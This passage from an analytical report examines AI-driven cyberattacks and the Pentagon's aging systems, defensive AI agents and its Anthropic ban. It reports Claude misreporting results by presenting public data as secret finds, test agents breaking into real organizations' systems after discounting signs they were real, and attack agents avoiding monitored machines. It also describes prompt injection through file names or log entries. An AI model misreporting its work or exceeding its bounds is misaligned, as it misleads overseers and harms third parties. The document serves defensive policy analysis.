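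Claude also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. Dan Tentler, a security specialist, told Ars Technica it was hard to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than other people could. Others complained that Anthropic had not published the technical traces needed to check its claims. The 80 to 90 percent figure measures the amount of work, so it may give little weight to the person who picks the target and decides what to steal.

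By 2026 several companies had found evidence of AI-driven attacks on servers that hackers had left open. In June the security company Hunt.io discovered 13 servers in Hong Kong with victims' source code, attack scripts and the hackers' logs, according to SC Media's *Chinese actors leverage AI tools for automated cyberattacks* (2026). The hackers had used Claude Code and DeepSeek, a Chinese model, to rework attacks and write fake login pages. They stole employee data from a Thai government system and broke into an Afghan system for citizens' complaints. In the United States they seem to have got only as far as scouting.

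The largest campaign with detailed public evidence began on 17 October. CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) attributed it to Vapor Panda, a group the company links to China. The group used Artex, a free tool that coordinates several AI agents, with DeepSeek and a second commercial model. In 11 days it targeted more than 200 organizations in at least 14 countries.

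The group's successes included extensive break-ins at two Latin American foreign ministries and another at a Middle Eastern interior ministry, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says China-Linked Group Used ARTEX AI Agents and DeepSeek* (2026). The group also targeted 19 American organizations in industries including defense and nuclear energy. But CrowdStrike confirmed break-ins at only nine organizations, according to The Hacker News' *Chinese Hackers Use AI-Powered ARTEX to Target Over 200 Organizations Worldwide* (2026). That is less than 5 percent of the more than 200 targets, though there may have been others the company could not confirm.

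*ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) describes the campaign as one human operator directing many agents, which shared what they learned and tried another route when something blocked them. The agents also avoided computers that had security monitoring software. This is some reason to think that such software still deters AI attackers, and that an old machine that cannot run it would be a more likely target. Neither Bot Mutiny nor the earlier news report it relied on cited a government or victim confirming CrowdStrike's findings.

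*How AI is enabling faster, more dangerous cyber warfare* (Sabin, 2026) reports that Adam Meyers, who runs CrowdStrike's work on hacking groups, tried Artex and found that it could probe websites for weaknesses much faster than a person. Meyers added, "It's not magic," because the tools still need weaknesses to exploit. The article also reports a warning from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organizations with outdated technology would be especially vulnerable as AI speeds up familiar kinds of attack. This warning is close to Stanton's argument, and it comes from a government agency with no stake in the Pentagon's budget.

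### Attacks without a person directing them

In November 2026, Google reported what it believed was the first attack that AI had carried out from start to finish. The hackers' system monitored widely used software for new patches, worked out what each patch fixed, then wrote and launched an attack. Data on the hackers' server suggested that they had targeted French media, entertainment and education websites. The hackers left comments in Russian in their code, but Google did not name a group or a country.

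This case bears most directly on slow patching, because each new patch starts the attack. People still had to build the system and supply it with AI models. It also left obvious traces on the computers it attacked, which well-staffed defenders might notice quickly. Otto's account does not give the number of successful break-ins, so it is hard to judge how well the system worked.

Google's claim to have found the first such attack is open to dispute. An Israeli company has made the same claim about a suspected Chinese attack on Taiwan's government, according to Tom's Hardware. Security companies benefit from being first to report a new danger, and they may disagree about how much human involvement an attack can have and still count as "autonomous".

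There is less evidence that AI has produced zero-days for criminals. Google identified one attack on a previously unknown flaw and believed hackers had developed the attack with AI. The hackers planned to use it widely, but Google may have stopped them in time. Techzine noted that the flaw let attackers get around a second login check only if they already had a valid password. One case can't explain the 22 zero-days attackers used in August, and Otto did not report how many of those involved AI.

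Models also broke into real systems by accident during AI companies' tests in 2026. The evaluator METR found that about 700 OpenAI agents took part in the July attack on Hugging Face, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated. Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models entered outside organizations' systems. The company had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had discounted signs that the systems were real. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar incidents at Meta and Google.

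In these incidents, the models got into working systems that their owners had not prepared for a test, and nobody had told the models to attack those organizations. This partly answers the objection that AI succeeds only on practice networks. But the targets were not military networks. The companies were also testing advanced models with a great deal of computing power, so the incidents show what AI can do more clearly than what an ordinary criminal can do with it.

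### Links to the Pentagon's old systems

The closest cases are not known to have involved the Pentagon itself. Vapor Panda targeted 19 American organizations, including some in the defense industry, but the public accounts do not name them. Otto reported that hackers also used AI tools against an American aerospace organization, but the report does not indicate that the target was part of the Pentagon.

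Hackers may have reached equipment on military bases by simpler means. The Pentagon has been investigating suspected attacks on refrigeration systems at several bases during the summer of 2026, and investigators reportedly suspect Iran. Sabin did not report that the attackers used AI or that the systems were old, and found no clear evidence of AI in similar attacks on European supermarkets. Mike Searight, a former public-sector technology official, blamed this kind of attack on weaknesses that nobody had bothered to look for. If he is right, the attacks would support Stanton's complaint about neglect but not the claim that AI made the difference.

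AI may have been used against the Pentagon even though no case has been publicly confirmed. The department can keep an attack on a classified network secret, along with the age of the equipment and how long its staff took to patch it. Private security companies, which supplied most of the evidence about AI campaigns, mainly see their own customers' networks and whatever hackers leave exposed on the internet.

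The Pentagon itself may not know whether AI was involved in the break-in at the Defense Manpower Data Center. A victim's logs record which commands ran and when, but a command looks the same whether a person or an AI agent typed it. An unusually fast series of commands is a clue, but it could also come from an automatic script, which hackers used long before they had AI. CrowdStrike could be confident that Vapor Panda used AI because the group's server exposed transcripts of its agents at work. Investigators of the Data Center break-in would probably need a similar mistake by the intruders to settle the question.

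## The Pentagon's response and the evidence for it

Investigators may never learn whether AI helped the intruders at the Defense Manpower Data Center, but most of the Pentagon's remedies would also work against human attackers. Officials want to patch faster, buy standard equipment, adopt zero trust and put more of the department's computing under the CIO. They are also starting to use AI agents for defense, a newer idea with less evidence supporting it.

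### Patching and standard equipment

Since the late 1990s, the department has sent out alerts about serious flaws, and the owners of affected equipment have had to install the patch by a set date. If they can't, they can keep the equipment running by filing a plan of action and milestones. Stanton's problem is mainly that owners get too many exceptions. According to Lawrence, Stanton said "No more" to deferred maintenance when he spoke at the Billington conference, but he did not set a maximum delay.

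Since 2024 his command has inspected networks with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments, which focus on the weaknesses that attackers use most. The older inspections checked compliance with a much longer list of rules. The results of the new assessments aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether patching has sped up.

The evidence for prompt patching is strong. Anthropic's Mythos Preview wrote working attacks for more than half of the known Linux flaws it tried to exploit, and patching a flaw stops attacks that depend on it.

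But patching in a hurry is risky. In July 2024 CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its security software to customers everywhere at once. The update crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, and technicians had to repair many of them by hand. Large organizations can limit this danger by installing patches in stages. A base might patch 20 office computers on the first day, the rest of the office on the second, and the equipment that carries combat communications when a commander agrees to a time. The process could still take days instead of months.

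Standard equipment would make patching faster, because staff should test a patch on each kind of device that will receive it. If a base has 40 models of switch and router, and each model gets four patches a year, its staff must run 160 tests a year. With five models, they would run 20. But if every base used the same models, a bad patch that passed testing could disable equipment at all of them.

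Neither remedy seems to have a fund of its own. The owner of a switch normally uses operating money to patch it, and standard equipment arrives mostly through DISA's network moves, which will last until at least fiscal 2028.

### Zero trust by September 2027

The department's 2022 zero trust strategy divides the work into 152 activities, such as listing every device, requiring a second proof of identity at login and splitting a network into small sections. The components must finish 91 of these, known as the target level, by 30 September 2027 and have longer to complete the other 61.

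Zero trust can stop an attack that combines several small flaws, even if none of them has been repaired. Suppose an intruder has infected a clerk's laptop, stolen a technician's password, and wants to take over the computer that manages a base's switches. If that computer accepts technicians' logins only from their own registered machines, the password won't work from the clerk's laptop. The intruder would have to take over the technician's machine as well, which gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

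The Navy has reported some of the clearest progress. In 2024 it announced that Flank Speed, its cloud service for email and office work, had met all 91 target activities and all but one of the others. But Flank Speed is a modern service, and an old payroll system may support only logins with a username and password. Staff can put a newer gateway in front of such a system to check users, but they first need to find every other way into it.

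Many of the business programs that GAO reviewed in 2025 had not started. Davies, the CIO, told senators in March 2026 that she was accelerating the work but gave no department-wide figures, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript. Components must fund most of the work from their own budgets, where zero trust competes with other priorities.

Completing all 91 activities would not prove that a network was safe, because a component can install a tool that records suspicious logins without assigning anyone to read the records. Red-team tests would show whether defenders detect attackers, but Thunderdome had not had a realistic test by the end of fiscal 2024.

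### The CIO's plan and the 2027 budget

Davies told the senators that her plan to unify the department's computing and cybersecurity had four parts. The first covers the physical network, from undersea cables to data centers. The second covers software and data, including the business systems that the department wants to modernize or close. In the third, her office would replace security checklists with automated, continuous monitoring. The fourth covers personnel and includes a new certification program for cyber staff.

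Divided control caused much of the trouble with JRSS, which is a good case for giving one office more power. But the components still control most of the computing money. Unless Davies gets some of that control, a service could accept her plan and then leave the necessary equipment out of its budget. She gave the senators no dates or savings targets for the plan in the open session.

Davies also wants to use the department's skilled people "in a much more effective way" (Graham, 2026, *‘We have to throw technology at the cyber problem,’ Pentagon CIO says*). In November a senior official announced that AI would be a basic part of cybersecurity training (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

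The 2027 budget request also favors AI. U.S. Cyber Command asked for $138 million for a project called "AI for Cyber Operations", up from $5 million the year before (Matishak, 2026, *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role*). The command wants tools that can sort through large amounts of data and respond to threats faster than people can. Such tools might detect an intruder on an old switch, but the Pentagon would still need to replace the switch.

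Congress can also act through its annual defense policy bill, which sets rules and deadlines but doesn't provide money. Davies said her office was using the fiscal 2026 law to recruit and keep cyber staff. For upkeep, one of the most useful provisions would be a requirement for regular reports on how many devices are past end of support and how long patches take to install. Even if those reports were classified, lawmakers could see whether the backlog was shrinking.

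### AI agents as defenders

The Army's Project Griffin is a pilot program to build AI agents that respond to attacks. In August 2026 the Army asked companies for ideas and received more than 100 submissions. It chose Amazon Web Services and the technology company World Wide Technology, according to *Army taps AWS and WWT to boost AI-enabled cybersecurity initiative* (Harper, 2026). The pilot is worth $2.6 million in total, which is small for a service with so many networks.

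The agents will read data from sensors on the Army's networks and assess whether an event is part of an attack. If an agent is confident enough, it will act through security tools the Army already uses, such as Microsoft Defender. For example, it could change firewall settings and patch vulnerabilities, according to SC Media's *Army seeks AI agents for cyber defense amid evolving threats* (2026).

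Administrators will be able to set how confident an agent must be before it acts. Lawrence (2026) reported in *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* that the Army also wants a record of every action, an "undo" function, and a master switch that stops pending actions within seconds.

The confidence setting matters because attacks are rare compared with ordinary traffic. Suppose the agents examine a million events a day, of which 20 belong to an attack. If they block all 20 but also block one in every 10,000 harmless events, they will make about 100 mistakes a day, and five out of six blocked events will be harmless. Administrators can raise the setting to reduce these mistakes, but more of the attack will then get through.

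Wayne Sok, who manages the Army's defensive cyber products, worried about two other problems. One is cost, because AI companies charge by the amount of text a model processes and the Army's sensors produce a great deal of data. The other is that attackers could target the agents themselves. An agent that can change firewalls would be a valuable target, and because an AI model can mistake text for instructions, an intruder might hide a command in a file name or log entry that the agent will read.

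Army Cyber Command is also building its own agents. In April 2026 it set up Task Force Lexington, a team of nearly a dozen people, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (Lawrence, 2026). The team gives each agent a narrow job, such as network analyst, and trains it in a sandbox, a closed-off practice environment. People check the agent's work and retrain it before letting it onto the Army's part of the DODIN, then gradually loosen its limits.

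The task force has planned a team of agents to do the work of a Cyber Protection Team, one of the military units that hunt for intruders. It is also sharing its tools with Stanton's command. News reports in May 2026 described another AI task force, run jointly by U.S. Cyber Command and the NSA.

Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, said in October that none of its AI agents had strayed. That is encouraging but weak evidence, because the agents had narrow jobs and the command was judging its own agents. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* provides the best public evidence that AI defenders work, but its networks were simulated, so blocking the wrong connection didn't put anyone in danger.

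### Testing a change before making it

Stanton accepts that the military needs automated defenses because "static defenses will not work" against attackers with AI. But a change made by an AI agent could disconnect troops in the middle of a firefight, so he wants anyone who uses agents on his network to be able to code and to understand how traffic flows. The new AI training is therefore useful only if staff also learn these older skills.

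The Army's undo function doesn't solve Stanton's problem, because an agent's changes need to be checked before they take effect. If an agent blocked a connection by mistake, an operator could restore it a minute later, but soldiers would have no radio in the meantime.

The digital copy of the network that Stanton suggested could provide that check. If an intruder is using a certain type of traffic, an agent could first block that traffic on the copy so that staff can see which services stop working. If a radio gateway stops working because it uses the same traffic, staff can block only the intruder's machine instead.

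The test works only if the copy includes the radio gateway, and the copy may lack equipment that nobody recorded. Keeping the copy up to date also takes work, because units in the field move their equipment and reconnect it differently.

Testing also slows the defenders down. A sensible compromise would let agents act immediately on office computers, where a mistake might interrupt someone's email for an hour, but require a person's approval before they act on anything that carries combat communications. The Army's plan for different levels of confidence would allow that, but Stanton's staff would first have to know which circuits carry those communications.

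### The dispute over Anthropic

The Pentagon has banned products from Anthropic, which makes some of the leading tools for finding software flaws. In February 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth for assurances that the military would not use the company's models for surveillance of Americans or for weapons without human control. Hegseth refused, arguing that suppliers don't get to decide how the military uses what it buys.

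The department then declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", a legal label meant for suppliers whose products might be sabotaged or otherwise endanger military systems. On 6 March Davies ordered the company's products removed from department systems within 180 days, with a process for exceptions. The military was using Anthropic's Claude in the war with Iran at the time. Senator Jack Reed told Davies it seemed odd to keep using a product the department had called a risk. She answered that the department would not interfere with operations and was allowing a reasonable time to replace Claude.

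Two weeks after that exchange, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. NSA officials argued that without it they would have much more trouble finding and patching vulnerabilities in the Pentagon's systems, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.S. military wants AI dominance, but feuds and China may thwart it*. Although the NSA is part of the Defense Department, it was allowed to keep using versions of Mythos on an "experimental" basis. It uses them to test the military's network defenses and look for weaknesses in foreign networks.

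In mid-July the Air Force told many of the largest contractors to remove Anthropic's products from their software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. In August it told them they did not have to do so for now. A Pentagon official described the reprieve as temporary, and officials said nearly all the military systems that had used Claude had switched to other models.

The 180-day period ended on 2 September. The next day, Curi (2026) reported in *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* that the ban still stood, although the administration was not united on it.

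The courts have not settled the matter either. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled against the government, finding that the government wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticizing it. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation 2–1, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority thought the department had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that openly enforcing restrictions was not the kind of risk the law covers.

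Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the request was still pending on 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the court would probably grant the request because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

The ban probably matters less to the Pentagon's defenders now than it did in April, because other companies, such as OpenAI, can now supply models that are very good at exploiting flaws. Kane and Chaudhry (2026) report in *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* that on 1 May the department raised the number of AI suppliers approved for its most highly classified networks from one to eight. They warn that it had not added enough staff or testing capacity to evaluate all these models. The Pentagon also benefits when a software company uses Mythos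 to find a flaw in a product the military buys, since the military receives the patch like any other customer.

The changing orders may do more harm than the ban. A contractor that used Claude to check an old program for flaws might have stopped in July and restarted in August, and might now have to plan to stop again. Parts of the NSA also lost access to a newer model, Mythos 5, in June after the White House imposed limits on it (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits*). By August the agency wanted access to every AI model, which would make it less dependent on any one supplier (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

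### Whether AI makes old code cheaper to replace

The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the Pentagon does not let its staff use Claude to write code. Yet Claude did much of the work in one of the best-known software rewrites of 2026, which Jarred Sumner described in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*. Sumner moved about 535,000 lines of Bun, a set of tools for programmers, to the Rust language in 11 days, with one engineer supervising the AI.

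GitHub, which hosts programmers' code, rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent in about three and a half months, producing more than 800,000 lines. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, by Engineer's Codex, reports that the AI cost about $120,000 and cites one engineer's estimate that the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

GitHub's bill works out to about 15 cents a line. MOCAS, the Pentagon's contract payment system, has over 2 million lines, so at that price the AI would cost about $300,000, while the department approved a contract worth up to $142 million to modernize the system. The comparison is rough, because GitHub's bill doesn't include its engineers' pay and COBOL is a very different language. But it suggests that writing the new code is no longer the expensive part of modernization.

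Making sure the new system does the same job is the expensive part. Each of the dozens of systems connected to MOCAS may rely on some undocumented quirk. If the new version rounds a payment differently, the fault could affect thousands of contracts before anyone notices. Staff would probably have to run both versions side by side for months, investigating every difference and patching both systems.

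Military programs are harder to rewrite for other reasons. Anyone rewriting SACCS, the nuclear messaging system, would have to separate what the program was supposed to do from the peculiarities of its old IBM computer. Classified code has to stay on approved networks, which limits the choice of AI models. The finished program also needs an authority to operate, and the approval process hasn't sped up as much as coding has.

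AI may be more useful at first for explaining old programs, such as the COBOL system that DFAS wants to reverse-engineer. A model could draft a description of the code for the system's users to correct. The description would help even if the department kept the program for another ten years.

AI can also help prove that code has certain security properties. In a formal proof, a computer checks every step of an argument that a program will always behave in a stated way. Unlike a test, which tries only some inputs, a proof can cover all of them. Such proofs used to be rare because they took so much expert work. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years.

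In October 2026 Anthropic and the company Theorem announced machine-checkable proofs for 123 open-source software libraries, collections of code that other programs reuse. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that Claude wrote the proofs and sometimes had to fix flaws in the code first. One proof shows that certain test programs for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

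A proof covers only the property someone specified. A program proven to have no memory errors can still show a clerk's password to the wrong person. To prove a payment system correct, someone would have to define exactly what a correct payment is, and the Pentagon's rules on that fill many volumes. Proofs therefore suit small, critical pieces of code, such as the part of a gateway that reads incoming traffic, better than they suit the whole of MOCAS.

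None of this replaces worn-out network hardware. The department usually doesn't own the code inside its commercial network equipment, so it can't rewrite that code when the maker stops supporting it. AI could make the department's own software much cheaper to replace without lowering the cost of replacing hardware at its bases.

### When replacement will take years

Until a replacement arrives, staff can isolate an old system, monitor it closely or retire it without replacing it.

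| Measure | How it works | Suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | Blocks all connections except the few the system needs | Systems with few users and connections | Someone may open a new route, such as a memory stick |
| Monitoring | Watches the system's traffic for signs of an attack | Systems that must stay connected | It fails if nobody responds to the alarms |
| Retirement | Moves the data and shuts the system down | Systems that few people need or that duplicate others | Other systems may depend on it |

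Isolation is often the quickest of the three. Staff can put a firewall in front of an old server and allow only one program on one other computer to connect to it. If the server only needs to send data out, a one-way link can stop anything from coming in. But people can still carry malware into an isolated system, as they did with agent.btz. Isolation also tends to weaken over time, because people find good reasons to add connections.

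Systems such as MOCAS exchange data with too many others to be disconnected, so they depend more on monitoring. Old machines often can't run modern security software, but a sensor on the network beside them can monitor their traffic. It may detect, for example, a payment system that has started contacting a foreign server. Staff can also program a firewall to block a known attack, which gives some protection to a machine that will never receive the patch. The department has to budget for sensors and for people to investigate the alarms, or another intruder could go undetected for as long as the ones at the Defense Manpower Data Center did.

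Retirement is the only one of the three that ends the need for upkeep. The savings that the inspector general expected from closing old financial systems could pay for isolating and monitoring others. But the department has often missed its closing dates, and maintenance is easy to skip on a system that is due to close soon because nobody wants to spend money on it. If the closing date slips by two years, the system stays unpatched and exposed for those years unless someone isolates it or restores its upkeep.
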